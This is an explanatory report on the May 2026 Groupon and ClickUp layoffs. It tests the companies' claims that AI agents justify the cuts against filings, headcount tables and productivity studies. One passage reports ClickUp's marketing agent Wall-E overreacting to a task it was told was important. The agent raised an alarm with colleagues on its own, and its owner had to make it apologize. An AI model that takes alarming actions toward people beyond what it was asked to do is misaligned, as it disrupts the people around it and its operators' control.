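# The Groupon and ClickUp layoffs of May 2026 and the case that AI explains them

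## The two companies before 2026

In late May 2026 two American technology companies announced large job cuts and gave artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason. ClickUp, which makes software for organizing office work, dismissed 22% of its staff. Groupon, an online marketplace for discounted local services, had about 1,700 employees and disclosed a plan to cut up to 400 positions. It is hard to tell whether AI explains these cuts, partly because both companies had cut staff several times before for other reasons, and partly because ClickUp is private and publishes no accounts that outsiders could use to check its statements.

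### How Groupon earns money

Groupon began in Chicago in November 2008. Restaurants, spas and other local businesses, which Groupon calls merchants, offer discounted services on its website and app. The customer buys a voucher from Groupon and redeems it with the merchant. Groupon keeps part of the price and passes the rest to the merchant. It also sells goods and travel, but local services brought in $124.5 million of its $132.7 million revenue in the last quarter of 2025.

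Groupon's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 10 March defines three measures that the company regularly reports. Billings are what customers pay, minus refunds, discounts and sales taxes. Revenue is mostly what Groupon keeps after paying merchants their share. Adjusted EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (the yearly write-down of equipment, software and similar assets). It also excludes pay in shares and "special charges", including the costs of formal restructurings.

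Suppose a customer pays $50 for a massage voucher and Groupon sends $35 to the spa. Billings are $50 and revenue is $15. If Groupon spends $13 on advertising, salaries and computing, its adjusted EBITDA is $2. Suppose it also gave its staff shares worth $1, wrote down its equipment by $1 and paid $2 in severance. Groupon has then lost $2 on the voucher, but its adjusted EBITDA is still $2 because that measure excludes the last three expenses.

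In 2025 Groupon had billings of $1.7 billion and revenue of $498.4 million, so it kept about 29 cents of each dollar that customers spent. It reported adjusted EBITDA of $69.3 million and a net loss from continuing operations of $81.1 million. Adjusted EBITDA excludes the cost of severance, so a layoff raises it as soon as the company stops paying the wages.

### Groupon's earlier job cuts

In September 2015 Groupon announced that it would cut 1,100 jobs, almost 10% of its workforce, most of them in its international "Deal Factory" and customer service divisions (Addady, 2015, *This is why Groupon plans to cut 1,100 jobs worldwide*). Its chief operating officer, Rich Williams, explained that bringing its technology to more than 40 countries did not pay at that point. ABC7 Chicago's *Groupon to cut 1,100 jobs, about 10 percent of work force* (2015) listed seven markets that Groupon was leaving,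 including Morocco and Uruguay. Groupon expected to spend about $35 million in cash on the cuts and to reinvest most of the savings in the business. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large restructurings, put the cut at 9.3% of staff, which implies a workforce of nearly 12,000. It also noted press reports that Groupon might automate some services.

A much larger cut came in April 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic had closed restaurants, venues and spas, and Groupon sold half as many local deals in March as it had a year before. Groupon's *Form 8-K* (2020) attributed the restructuring to Covid-19 and to a strategy the company had announced before the pandemic. Groupon expected to dismiss or furlough about 2,800 employees. A first phase would permanently cut 1,400 positions and save over $140 million a year once complete. Groupon had 4,159 employees at the end of 2020, down from 6,345 a year earlier,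 according to Stocknear's *Groupon Inc. (GRPN)*.

Groupon's customer numbers did not recover. In August 2022 the company dismissed over 500 of its 3,416 employees, or 15%, after a quarterly loss of about $91 million (Morris, 2022, *Groupon cuts 500 jobs as sales slump*). Kedar Deshpande, then chief executive, told staff in a message quoted by the Chicago Sun-Times that "our cost structure and our performance are not aligned". In January 2023 the board approved a second phase of the same plan, which would cut another 500 jobs. PYMNTS's *Groupon Eliminating 500 Jobs as It Continues Restructuring Plans* put the expected annualized savings at $70 million, or about $140,000 per job.

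Deshpande's fuller explanation, in Groupon's *Q2 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), partly resembles what companies now say about AI. More than 60% of North American merchants had used Groupon's self-service platform that year, so he wanted a smaller sales force. A long project to move the company's computer systems to the cloud was about to end, so he wanted fewer technical staff. His managers had spent three months looking for ways to "automate how we work". His prepared remarks did not mention AI, and ChatGPT did not appear until that November. Groupon cut its sales staff when software was already taking over some of the selling and the company's business was shrinking, so nobody outside the company could say how many of the 500 jobs went for each reason.

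Groupon's headcount kept falling after these announcements. The table combines year-end employee numbers from Stock Analysis' *Groupon, Inc. (GRPN)* with annual results from edgar.tools, which extracts data from company filings. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, and the last column shows gross profit per employee.

| Year | Employees at year end | Revenue ($ million) | Gross profit ($ million) | Gross profit per employee |
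|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,675 | 967 | 737 | $201,000 |
| 2022 | 2,904 | 599 | 523 | $180,000 |
| 2023 | 2,213 | 515 | 451 | $204,000 |
| 2024 | 2,079 | 493 | 444 | $214,000 |
| 2025 | 1,734 | 498 | 453 | $261,000 |

Over these four years Groupon lost 53% of its employees and 48% of its revenue. The revenue figure somewhat overstates the decline, because until late 2021 Groupon counted the full price of some of the goods it sold as revenue, and after that only its own share. Gross profit, which this change affects less, fell by 39%. For most of the period, then, the workforce shrank roughly in proportion to the business.

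In 2025, by contrast, Groupon ended the year with 345 fewer employees, a drop of 17%, while gross profit rose slightly. Dusan Senkypl, who now leads the company, called it the first year in a decade in which both billings and revenue had grown. Gross profit per employee rose 22%, but the employee count excludes independent contractors, so moving work from employees to contractors would also raise this figure. Groupon also booked charges for a restructuring in Italy during 2024 and 2025. Still, it lost nearly as many employees in 2025 as it would announce cutting in May 2026, and it did so before starting Project Foundry, its programme to rebuild the company around AI.

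Groupon repeated the figure of 1,734 employees in the proxy statement it sent to shareholders on 28 April 2026, and The American Bazaar (2026) used it to calculate the size of the May cut. The count dates from 31 December 2025, so it was nearly five months old by the time of the cut.

### ClickUp

Zeb Evans and Alex Yurkowski founded ClickUp in 2017, at first as a tool for their own use, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The San Diego company sells subscriptions to online project management software, which teams use to keep their tasks, documents, schedules and messages together. It has added AI features in recent years, and by February 2026 it was offering "Super Agents", which customers can set up without writing code to carry out tasks inside the application. ClickUp therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that agents can run an office, and whatever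 Evans says about agents at his own company also advertises its product.

Investors valued ClickUp at $4 billion in October 2021, when it raised $400 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global. Sacra put its 2022 revenue at $150 million, so the valuation was about 27 times that year's revenue. News reports in 2026 still called ClickUp a $4 billion company, but that valuation dates from the end of a boom in software shares and may be far from what a buyer would pay today.

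ClickUp's revenue has since grown considerably. In September 2025 the company announced that it had passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, and had more than 20 million users. Its February 2026 release repeated the $300 million figure. The revenue and user figures are the company's own. Evans told Axios (2025) that the company had a stock market listing in mind.

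Evans had been thinking about a stock market listing for some time. ClickUp cut 7% of its staff in May 2022 and another 10%, about 90 people, in July 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Productivity software startup ClickUp lets go 10% of its workforce* (2023). SPEEDA Edge, a business research service, reported that the 2023 cut affected software engineers as well as customer support, and that ClickUp moved some of the support roles to cheaper regions. Evans said at the time that the change would make ClickUp "a best-in-class IPO-ready company in efficiency", as quoted in People Matters' *ClickUp, valued at $4B, to lay off 10% of employees*. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. A company that hopes to list its shares has good reason to show investors lower costs, with or without AI.

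If the 90 people ClickUp laid off in 2023 were 10% of its staff, it had about 900 employees before that cut and a little over 800 after it. The workforce then grew to 1,300 by May 2026, according to Shibu in *ClickUp Lays Off 22% of Staff in AI Restructuring*, which would put the number dismissed that month at close to 290. The 1,300 figure is somewhat uncertain. The Next Web's *ClickUp cuts 22 per cent of staff* mentions roughly 3,000 AI agents inside the company and a ratio of three agents to each employee, which implies a staff of about 1,000. A 22% cut from 1,300 would leave about that many, but the ratio comes from a *Fortune* profile published some days before the layoffs.

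### What AI agents could do by spring 2026

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent takes an action, such as opening a file or searching a database, reads the result, and chooses the next action, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or gets stuck.

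Agents had advanced furthest in software. By spring 2026 an engineer could describe a change in ordinary language and have a coding agent find and edit the relevant code, run the tests and fix its own errors before a person reviewed the result. In office work, agents could sort and answer routine messages, look up and update customer records, compile reports and pass difficult cases to a person.

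It is unclear how much of a job this amounted to, and most of what is known about the two companies comes from their chief executives. In March 2026 Senkypl named Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, as one of Groupon's tools, and told investors that he wanted AI to write 100% of the company's code by the end of the year, as MarketBeat reported. That target doesn't show how much of the engineers' time had gone into writing code. At ClickUp, Evans required staff to consult an agent trained to stand in for him before they contacted him directly. He also argued that the best engineers no longer wrote code but directed agents that did, and that other people's use of AI slowed those engineers down because somebody had to review the extra code. If he is right, the number of agents in a company is a poor measure of the work they replace. In the count of 3,000, an agent that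 drafts a weekly summary counts the same as one that handles a whole support queue.

### What each company has to disclose

Groupon is listed on Nasdaq, so it must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. It files audited accounts once a year and unaudited accounts after each of the first three quarters. Between these filings, it must report major events on a Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* lists these events, which include restructuring plans that will bring material charges, meaning charges large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. A company that lays off workers under such a plan must disclose the decision, along with costs such as severance once it can estimate them.

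As an exception to the usual timing, a company dismissing employees need not file an 8-K until it has told the people affected (SEC, 2017). The filing date therefore shows when the news came out, which can be well after the decision. A company may not mislead investors in a filing, but the reason it gives for a layoff is its own account, and the SEC does not check before publication whether software has taken over the work.

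Private companies have to disclose much less to the public. Those that raise money from venture capital funds, as ClickUp did, can usually rely on exemptions that require a short notice at most. A company must start filing regular reports when it sells shares to the public or lists them on an exchange. Under SEC rules, the duty can also begin when a company has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with 2,000 registered holders, or 500 who are not accredited (broadly, wealthy or professional) investors. ClickUp publishes no accounts. Evans announced the May 2026 cut in a post on X, and securities law did not require him to tell the public how many people had lost their jobs, what their severance would cost or how much ClickUp expected to save.

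## Groupon's plan to rebuild around AI, January to May 2026

On 11 March 2026, the day after Groupon published its 2025 results, chief executive Dusan Senkypl told analysts that the company's first priority for the year was to become "AI-native". Groupon uses the term for a company that designs its work around AI agents from the start, but the term has no agreed definition or measure. Senkypl used it for two different plans. He expected customers to send their own AI agents to look for local deals, and wanted Groupon's systems ready by the middle of the year for those agents to start purchases. The other plan, which led to the layoffs, concerned the work of Groupon's own staff.

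In Groupon's *GRPN Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Senkypl answered a written question about the productivity gains Groupon was already seeing, especially in engineering. He said he wanted all employees to become managers of AI agents. He expected the product and engineering teams to merge into a single group of "builders", each able to take a feature from first design to finished software, and thought this could increase the company's output of new features at least tenfold. He said he saw gains of that size in individuals, but he gave no figure for the engineering department as a whole. Groupon also announced a board committee on AI that day. Its chair, Amit Shah, runs the AI company InstaLILY and used to be president of the online florist 1-800-Flowers.com.

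Groupon launched Project Foundry, the programme meant to carry out the second plan, in the first quarter of 2026. From March, the company's senior managers met about it weekly and sometimes daily. They mapped how their departments worked, set up initial agents and judged whether their teams were ready to use more.

### The tools in each department

*GRPN 2026 Q1 Earnings Commentary* (2026), Groupon's 7 May letter to shareholders, describes Foundry department by department. The most ambitious tool, still a pilot, used AI voice agents to phone small and medium-sized merchants and arrange meetings with Groupon's salespeople.

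Groupon's sales staff and the teams that write its deal pages regularly used Groupon IQ, a tool for creating and managing deals. Groupon did not disclose how many deals the tool produced or how much time it saved. The company also showed AI-written summaries of customer reviews across its marketplace. Groupon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report, warns investors that AI tools could generate false deal terms and leave the company liable for deceptive trade practices.

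Groupon was using software to run its search advertising and to raise its ranking in unpaid search results. The software compared campaigns, generated ad variants and tested them continuously. A small team working with AI agents also wrote pages about particular localities. Groupon credited these pages with a recovery in unpaid search traffic from mid-April, the only improvement in its business that it traced to agents. Large markets outside North America led the recovery, and Groupon had just moved those markets to a new website. Because Groupon also credited the new website with increasing search traffic and published no traffic figures, the agents' share of the improvement is unknown.

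Product teams had begun to start from a working demonstration built with AI instead of a written specification. In some cases they released simple features to customers without involving engineers in the usual way. Groupon did not say how many features this covered, but the words "simple" and "in some workflows" suggest it was a small part of the work.

Another of Groupon's examples fits the programme less well. Groupon had sorted its customers into detailed segments on a new customer data platform, and presented this as part of the change under Foundry, but in the same letter it described the platform as a project outside Foundry. In March Senkypl had said that the platform lets marketing staff set up a campaign by dragging and dropping, which used to take engineers weeks. This saves labour, but largely because the platform replaced in-house software that was more than ten years old.

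Foundry also changed how Groupon organized its staff. The company was forming small teams, which it calls "speedboats", each responsible for one customer or merchant outcome from start to finish. On the 8 May call, Senkypl said that one or two people could now do what had taken a team of five or six. Groupon also wanted fewer layers of management, and managers who build things themselves.

The effect of such teams on jobs depends on what Groupon does with the people they free. If it runs the same number of projects, cutting each team from five people to two means it needs 60% fewer people on them. If it runs more projects at once, it may not need to cut anyone. The technology doesn't determine this choice, and a company that is struggling to grow will probably cut more staff than one with more good projects than people to work on them.

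### The case for AI voice agents

Groupon had a reason to start with telephone calls. Small businesses are the core of its North American marketplace, and growth in their number had fallen from high single digits at the end of 2025 to roughly zero in the first quarter of 2026. Groupon wanted new merchants to provide about 10% of its local supply in North America, roughly double their existing share.

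On 8 May, Senkypl argued that voice agents could increase Groupon's capacity to call merchants. Salespeople in Chicago can make only so many calls a day, and only during Chicago working hours. Merchants are easiest to reach when business is slow, and that time differs by trade and time zone. A restaurant in Los Angeles may be quiet between three and five in the afternoon, which is five to seven in the evening in Chicago. Voice agents can call each merchant when business is slow, and Groupon can run as many of them at once as it wants to pay for.

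This is a good argument for making more calls, but it doesn't show that the calls bring in more merchants, which Groupon needs. Senkypl acknowledged that some merchants refuse to talk to an AI. He gave no figures for how many calls led to a meeting or how many meetings led to a deal, so it is impossible to say whether the agents sell better than people do.

In a hypothetical example, a salesperson calls 1,000 merchants and 40 agree to a meeting, while a voice agent calls 10,000 and 1% agree. The agent sets up 100 meetings, even though its success rate is a quarter of the salesperson's. But if the agent called the same 1,000 merchants in the salesperson's place, it would get only ten meetings, and some of the merchants who hung up might not take a second call from Groupon. The capacity argument is therefore strongest for merchants that nobody would otherwise have called, and weaker in a city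 where Groupon's staff already know most of the spas worth signing.

More calls would also solve only part of the problem. Groupon reported that renewals by existing merchants had slowed along with new sign-ups, and a cold call doesn't address the concerns of a spa owner who was disappointed with the last deal. Senkypl had said in March that Groupon cared about the quality of merchants' offers, not just the number of merchants. A system that makes it easier to call merchants could lead the company to sign more weak ones unless salespeople turn them down at the meeting.

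Groupon aimed to have voice agents set up most meetings with new merchants by the end of 2026, so that its salespeople could concentrate on closing deals. This target measures the agents' share of meetings, so Groupon could reach it by having its staff make fewer calls. A better test would be the number of new merchants who sign and are still on the marketplace six months later. Groupon also expected every manager to be using agents daily by the end of June, and Senkypl wanted AI to write all the company's code by December. Both targets measure how much AI the company uses, so Groupon could meet them without selling more vouchers.

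The argument is also odd alongside a layoff, because if AI agents bring in more meetings, Groupon needs more people to hold them, at least until software can close deals too. The most exposed staff would be those who mainly arrange appointments, and Groupon has not said how many of them it had.

### The first quarter of 2026

Groupon published its first-quarter results on the same day as the letter. Billings were $383 million, down 1% from a year earlier, and revenue was flat at $117 million. Adjusted EBITDA fell from $15.3 million to $12.8 million, slightly below the company's forecast. Groupon lost $12.6 million on its continuing operations, compared with a profit of $8.0 million a year earlier, though exchange rates account for most of that change.

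Senkypl said in Groupon's press release, *Global Revenue flat and Billings down 1%* (2026), that the results "do not yet reflect" the rebuilding around AI. Groupon said in its quarterly accounts that it could not yet reasonably estimate the programme's financial effect. It blamed the weak quarter on the slowdown among small merchants, fewer deals with large brands, severe winter weather, and less traffic from unpaid search and from its own emails and notifications.

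Groupon nevertheless reduced its headcount by about 5% during the quarter, from 1,734 to 1,645, and presented this as part of the move to "AI-native execution". The table shows Groupon's staff at the end of each quarter beside its billings and revenue. Sales staff include people who support the salesforce.

| Quarter | Sales staff | Other staff | Total staff | Billings ($ million) | Revenue ($ million) |
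|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 676 | 1,403 | 2,079 | 430 | 130.4 |
| Q1 2025 | 694 | 1,310 | 2,004 | 386 | 117.2 |
| Q2 2025 | 556 | 1,258 | 1,814 | 417 | 125.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 560 | 1,179 | 1,739 | 416 | 122.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 634 | 1,100 | 1,734 | 446 | 132.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 643 | 1,002 | 1,645 | 383 | 117.2 |

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Groupon's sales staff grew by nine, while its staff in all other areas, including engineering, customer service and administration, fell by 98. This is consistent with an AI programme that was already changing engineering work while its AI sales agents were still being tested.

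The fall of 98 in staff outside sales in the first quarter of 2026 is also consistent with what Groupon had been doing for a year. It was only slightly larger than usual, since the number had fallen by between 52 and 93 in every quarter of 2025. Foundry's managers did not start their regular meetings until March, and agents that Groupon set up then can hardly have taken over the work of people who had left by March 31. Staff may already have been using AI tools that made some of these jobs unnecessary, but Groupon has published no evidence of this. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Groupon lost 18% of its employees and earned the same revenue, and it said Foundry had not yet affected the results.

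The roughly $2 million in severance for the 5% cut reduced adjusted EBITDA because Groupon booked it as ordinary overhead, not as part of a formal restructuring. Without the severance, adjusted EBITDA would have been about $14.8 million, still a little below the year before.

### The further 15% and the reason for it

In the shareholder letter, Groupon also said it was considering a further staff cut of about 15% in the second quarter. On a staff of 1,645, that would be close to 250 people. The board had not yet approved the plan, and in some countries Groupon first had to consult employee representatives. The board later approved a larger cut of up to 400 jobs.

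Groupon set the size of the cut while its voice agents were still a pilot and before all its managers were using agents. It may have had internal estimates of how much work agents could take over, but it did not share them. The letter gives more weight to another explanation, that small teams with fewer layers of management above them act faster. By that explanation, Groupon was removing jobs because they had no place in its new organization, whether or not agents could do them. AI may still make the smaller teams workable, but an outsider would have to judge that by whether the teams deliver results.

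Senkypl said on the 8 May call that saving money was not the main motive, and the letter states that the purpose was to move at the speed an AI-native world requires. Groupon's finances partly support this account. The company had $226 million in cash at the end of March, so it was not cutting to survive. Between 10 March and 7 May it spent $29.7 million buying back its own shares, more than the $20 million to $25 million a year that it later estimated the layoffs would save, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groupon to Cut Up to 400 Jobs; COO Jiri Ponrt to Resign* (2026).

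But in the accounts it filed with the SEC, Groupon put cost first and listed speed as one aim among several. It said management was looking for ways to "better align the Company's cost structure" with the new way of working, become more efficient and nimble, and prepare for growth. It expected "additional significant cost-reduction and automation actions" to follow.

Groupon was also still forecasting adjusted EBITDA of $70 million to $75 million for 2026. It made $12.8 million in the first quarter and forecast $13 million to $15 million for the second. To meet its full-year forecast, it needed $42 million to $49 million in the second half, 10% to 28% more than the $38.4 million it made in the second half of 2025. Groupon said the increase would come from its new projects, better execution in North America and more marketing, though a smaller payroll would help more predictably than any of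 these.

Groupon also faced pressure from investors. Its shares fell from about $16 in January to about $10 in March, and some of its executives' pay depends on the share price. None of this shows that Senkypl misdescribed his motive, since a chief executive can use the same layoff to make a company both faster and cheaper to run. But the claim that cost came second is hard to test, because Groupon would have had good reason to make some cut even if it had never started Foundry.

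Between March and May, Groupon updated its list of risks for investors to warn that its public statements about AI might turn out not to be "adequately substantiated" or not to match what its systems could do. It also warned that its attempts at automation might partly or wholly fail, and that layoffs could deprive it of knowledge it needed. Companies publish such warnings to protect themselves in court, so the new one is not an admission that anything chief executive Senkypl said was false. But it suggests that Groupon's AI claims had become important enough to its share price that someone might sue over them.

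### Whether Groupon was cutting while growing

Senkypl also said on 8 May that this was the first time Groupon had cut jobs while growing. If so, the plan differs from the layoffs of 2020 and 2022, when the company was shrinking, and is more likely to have had a cause other than falling sales.

The claim that Groupon was growing holds for 2025, though more clearly for billings than for revenue. Groupon reported that billings rose 7% that year and revenue rose 1%, or 0.3% at constant exchange rates. Growth had slowed by the fourth quarter, when billings rose 4%, or 2% at constant exchange rates, and revenue at constant exchange rates did not grow.

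By the first quarter of 2026 the growth had stopped. At constant exchange rates, billings fell 3% and revenue 2%, and customers bought 5% fewer vouchers and other items. These comparisons include Giftcloud, a subsidiary Groupon has since sold. Groupon's published growth rates imply that Giftcloud brought in about $12 million of billings in the first quarter of 2025. Without that amount, Groupon's total billings rose by about 2%, but favourable exchange rates account for all of the rise. The number of active customers grew by 5% over the year, and local billings in the four largest European markets also grew.

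When Senkypl spoke, growth in 2026 was still a forecast. Groupon expected full-year revenue to rise by 3% to 5%. Because first-quarter revenue was flat and the company forecast at most 2% growth in the second quarter, reaching that range would require growth of about 5% to 9% in the second half. Second-quarter billings and revenue both fell 1%, short of the forecast, according to IT Business Net's *Groupon Reports Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

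The words "for the first time" are also doubtful, because Groupon was already making cuts while growing in 2025. Senkypl may have been thinking only of large announced layoffs. In that case the comparison is with the 2015 layoff, around the time when, by the company's own account, billings and revenue had last grown together. His statement is easiest to defend as a description of his own three years at Groupon, and even then it fits 2025 better than the spring of 2026.

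## ClickUp cuts 22% of its staff, 21 May 2026

On 21 May 2026 Zeb Evans, ClickUp's chief executive, announced in a post on X that the company had dismissed 22% of its employees. Carey reported in *ClickUp Cuts 22% of Its Workforce* (2026) that this was about 286 of 1,300 people. Evans wrote that the layoff "wasn't about cutting costs". Senkypl had given Groupon's investors a similar assurance two weeks earlier, but Evans also promised that most of the savings would go to the employees who stayed, some of whom could earn up to $1 million a year.

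### The argument in Evans's post

Evans described ClickUp as operating from a position of strength, took responsibility for the layoff and denied that financial stress had forced it, according to HRKatha's *ClickUp layoffs spark debate as CEO pushes ‘100x organisation’ vision* (2026).

He then argued that AI agents had changed what it takes to build software, and therefore which jobs a company needs. According to The Next Web, he thought ClickUp had to rebuild because gradually improving its existing systems would not be enough. The case for the layoff depends on this claim. Like Groupon's reasoning about its small teams, it implies that some jobs have no place in the new organization, whether or not an agent can do them.

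Evans said he wanted to build a "100x organization", in which staff who direct AI agents produce a hundred times the former output. News reports of the post mention no baseline for this figure. The output could be features released, customers served or revenue, and it could be compared with one employee's earlier work or the whole company's. Without a baseline, no one can tell how close ClickUp is to its goal.

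*This $4 Billion Startup Just Laid Off 22% of Employees* (Shibu, 2026) summarizes Evans as saying that functions that once required large teams now need fewer people. That is a stronger claim, because it means agents had already taken over work from the people who left. Shibu's direct quotations are about cost and pay, and The Next Web's longer summary is mostly about which kinds of job the new company needs.

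### Builders, system managers and front-liners

Evans named three kinds of employee that the new ClickUp needs.

Builders are engineers and product managers. Evans wanted "10x" builders, using an old software term for people ten times as productive as a typical colleague. In his view, the best engineers are valuable for how well they judge the code their agents write.

System managers automate their jobs and then take responsibility for the systems they have built. A person who used to compile a weekly sales report, for example, would set up an agent to compile it, then check the results and fix the agent when it goes wrong. Evans wrote that people who do this "will always have a job".

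Front-liners deal with customers. Evans expected customers to value human contact more as AI-written messages became common, so he wanted front-liners to spend nearly all their time in meetings, with software handling the preparation and follow-up.

He also expected product management and design to merge, with designers who understand customers doing more product management and product managers with a feel for design doing more designing. He claimed that user research would no longer hold projects up, because an employee could have an agent run and analyse a round of research by mentioning it in a message.

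*Gaurav Agarwal, COO of ClickUp*, Asplund's interview with ClickUp's president and chief operating officer, describes how a department makes this change. The team first lists its separate jobs. In customer support, these include sorting requests, answering them and updating the help pages, and the team can divide the requests further into technical and billing questions. It then builds an automated workflow for each job, usually from several agents and tools. Finally, it picks a measure close to the work, such as how fast new salespeople reach their targets, and checks whether the workflow improves it. As with Groupon's small teams, this process doesn't determine how many people a department should lose.

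The three categories suggest that someone who wrote code to other people's specifications, ran user research or supported salespeople without meeting customers would have had to become a system manager or leave. But the reports by The Next Web, Shibu and Carey did not break down the cut by department or give severance terms. The Next Web noted that Chinese courts have ruled that replacing workers with AI is not a legal ground for dismissing them, and that American workers have no such protection.

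Agarwal gave Asplund a reason for cutting staff that has little to do with AI. He said software companies had enjoyed high margins for fifteen years and had got into the habit of adding people because they could afford to. A customer account might have a salesperson, a success manager, a services consultant and a support specialist, and the customer might value only some of them. He said that testing what each activity adds had let him "cut fat quickly" and reduce overlap. He didn't connect this remark to the May layoff, and he may have meant earlier changes. Still, if some of the 286 held overlapping jobs, ClickUp could have cut those jobs without using AI agents.

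### The 3,000 agents

Three days before the layoff, *Outnumbered*, the *Fortune* profile of ClickUp (Lazzaro, 2026), reported that the company had about 3,000 agents and 1,300 employees. That is 2.3 agents per employee, although Lazzaro reported three. The layoff raised the ratio to almost exactly three without ClickUp adding any agents.

ClickUp had committed to agents in January, so most of this happened in under five months. The company keeps an organization chart of its agents that lists each one with the employee who owns it. The owner has to make sure the agent works, and the agent messages the owner when it needs information. The chart also shows what each agent costs to run. Evans had found one that cost $9 per run, but it ran too rarely to worry him.

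Some employees oversaw many agents. Andy Cabasso, a growth operations manager, had 37, which analysed data and reviewed meeting transcripts, among other tasks. Evans no longer read his email or the company's chat threads himself. An agent read them and sent him a summary laid out like a newspaper.

Lazzaro's most detailed example is Wall-E, an agent that Arianna Young, who works in marketing, built to organize online seminars. It coordinates speakers and schedules, which let Young go from one seminar a month to six. It has also made mistakes. Because Young had stressed that confirming a moderator was important, the agent treated the task as an emergency and alerted her colleagues, and she had to make it apologize to them.

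The gain is useful, and ClickUp apparently wanted the extra seminars because they were attracting many potential customers. But nobody lost a job in this example. Young used the agent to do more, and with six seminars a month the company needs more speakers and more salespeople to follow up. The example is better evidence that agents increase output than that ClickUp needed 286 fewer people.

Agarwal said an analyst used to complete three or four analyses a week, and ClickUp now does close to 600. That is 150 to 200 times one analyst's output, more than Evans's hundredfold gain. But the comparison is misleading if ClickUp has more than one analyst. A team of ten would have completed 30 to 40 a week, which would make the gain 15 to 20 times. An automated check of a chart is also easier to produce than an investigation that somebody asked for. Agarwal said the new system finds problems before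 anyone reports them, which may well be true, but he presented this as a gain in throughput and did not tie it to revenue.

His other example was of a much smaller gain. He said a company might use AI to cut the time it takes to get a new customer started by 27%, from 30 days to 22. Customers have to supply data, attend training and make their own decisions, and an agent at ClickUp can't do those things for them.

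Outside evidence from that spring was also mixed. Lazzaro cited a 2026 study in which researchers at Mercor, a firm that supplies training data and expertise to AI companies, tested agents based on leading models on 480 workplace tasks. Every agent failed most of them. AI agents have improved quickly, so the result is weak evidence of what they could do by December, but ClickUp had only the agents of early 2026 when it made its decision. An agent that fails most tasks on its own can still save time if an employee gives it the right tasks and corrects its work, but it can't easily replace that employee.

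### Writing code and reviewing it

Evans's claim about programming is more specific than the rest of his post, and others have measured parts of it. He argued that writing code no longer holds software teams back, because agents can do it quickly, and that people now have to judge what is worth building and whether the code is good. In his view, AI makes the best engineers far more productive unless they have to deal with everyone else's AI-written code. He called this the "great reckoning of AI coding" and expected every company to face it.

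Engineers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the product. Suppose a senior engineer has four hours a day for reviews and each takes half an hour, which allows eight a day. If five colleagues submit seven a day between them, the engineer can keep up. If AI lets them submit fourteen, the engineer must spend seven hours a day reviewing, let six requests pile up every day, or approve some without reading them properly. The team may then finish hardly any more features, even though it writes twice as much code.

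Evans therefore dismissed companies that celebrate 500% more pull requests, because they are counting volume instead of results.

*The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found a similar pattern in data from more than 10,000 developers. Developers in teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests than those in teams that used it little, but completed only 21% more tasks. Reviews took 91% longer. The report compared existing teams rather than running an experiment, so the teams may have differed in other ways, and Faros has an interest in showing companies that they need better measurements. But the numbers fit Evans's description of a review bottleneck well.

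His claim about the best engineers has weaker support. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the research organization METR in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason not to rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, including at ClickUp.

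The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those ClickUp was using a year later. In METR's follow-up, *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), developers who returned from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks out of the study that they did not want to do without AI.

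None of these measurements is close to a hundredfold gain. Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and even the doubling is in pull requests, the kind of count that Evans rejects. The measurements are averages, so they don't rule out much larger gains for a few exceptional people. But if Evans is right about the bottleneck, those gains are limited too. Suppose a feature takes an engineer ten hours, six writing code and four deciding what to build and checking the result. If agents wrote all the code instantly, the engineer would still need four hours, and would be 2.5 times as productive. To be a hundred times as productive, the engineer would have to do all the deciding and checking in six minutes.

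ClickUp could also let agents do more of the checking. Evans told Lazzaro that, as of May, its agents could not delete anything or merge code into the live product. This sensible precaution meant a person still had to approve every change.

Evans may have meant the value of the work rather than its quantity. An engineer who chooses the right feature, or builds a system that every department uses, can be worth far more to a company than one who writes a lot of code that customers ignore. Some people may have a hundred times the usual impact in this sense, but they could have had it before AI, and studies that count tasks and hours can't measure it.

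Evans's theory also suggests a motive for the layoff that news reports did not discuss. If most engineers' use of AI creates extra work for the best ones, dismissing some of the others could speed up the company even if no agent took over their work. Limiting the size of pull requests or training more people to review them might also have solved the problem. Without knowing how many engineers lost their jobs, outsiders can't tell whether this reasoning played a part.

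### The million-dollar salaries

Evans announced salary bands (the pay ranges a company sets for each job or level) that reached $1 million a year in cash. He said nearly anyone in the company could qualify by creating or managing AI systems that produced "100x impact". He argued that if the best people really produce a hundred times as much, a company can't do without them and should try to keep them for decades.

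He also wrote that "most savings from this change will flow directly back into the people who stay". ClickUp has not published what the dismissed employees cost, but if we assume $150,000 a year for each of the 286 jobs, including benefits and payroll taxes, the layoff would save about $43 million a year. More than half of that, at least $21 million, would have to go back to the staff. Shared equally among the remaining 1,014 people, it would be a raise of about $21,000 each. The same money could instead raise 28 people's pay from $250,000 to $1 million.

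The table repeats the calculation for other assumed costs. The last two columns are alternatives, since ClickUp can't spend the same money twice.

| Assumed yearly cost per job | Freed per year | Half of that | Equal raise for 1,014 people | Raises from $250,000 to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $28.6 million | $14.3 million | $14,100 | 19 people |
| $150,000 | $42.9 million | $21.5 million | $21,200 | 28 people |
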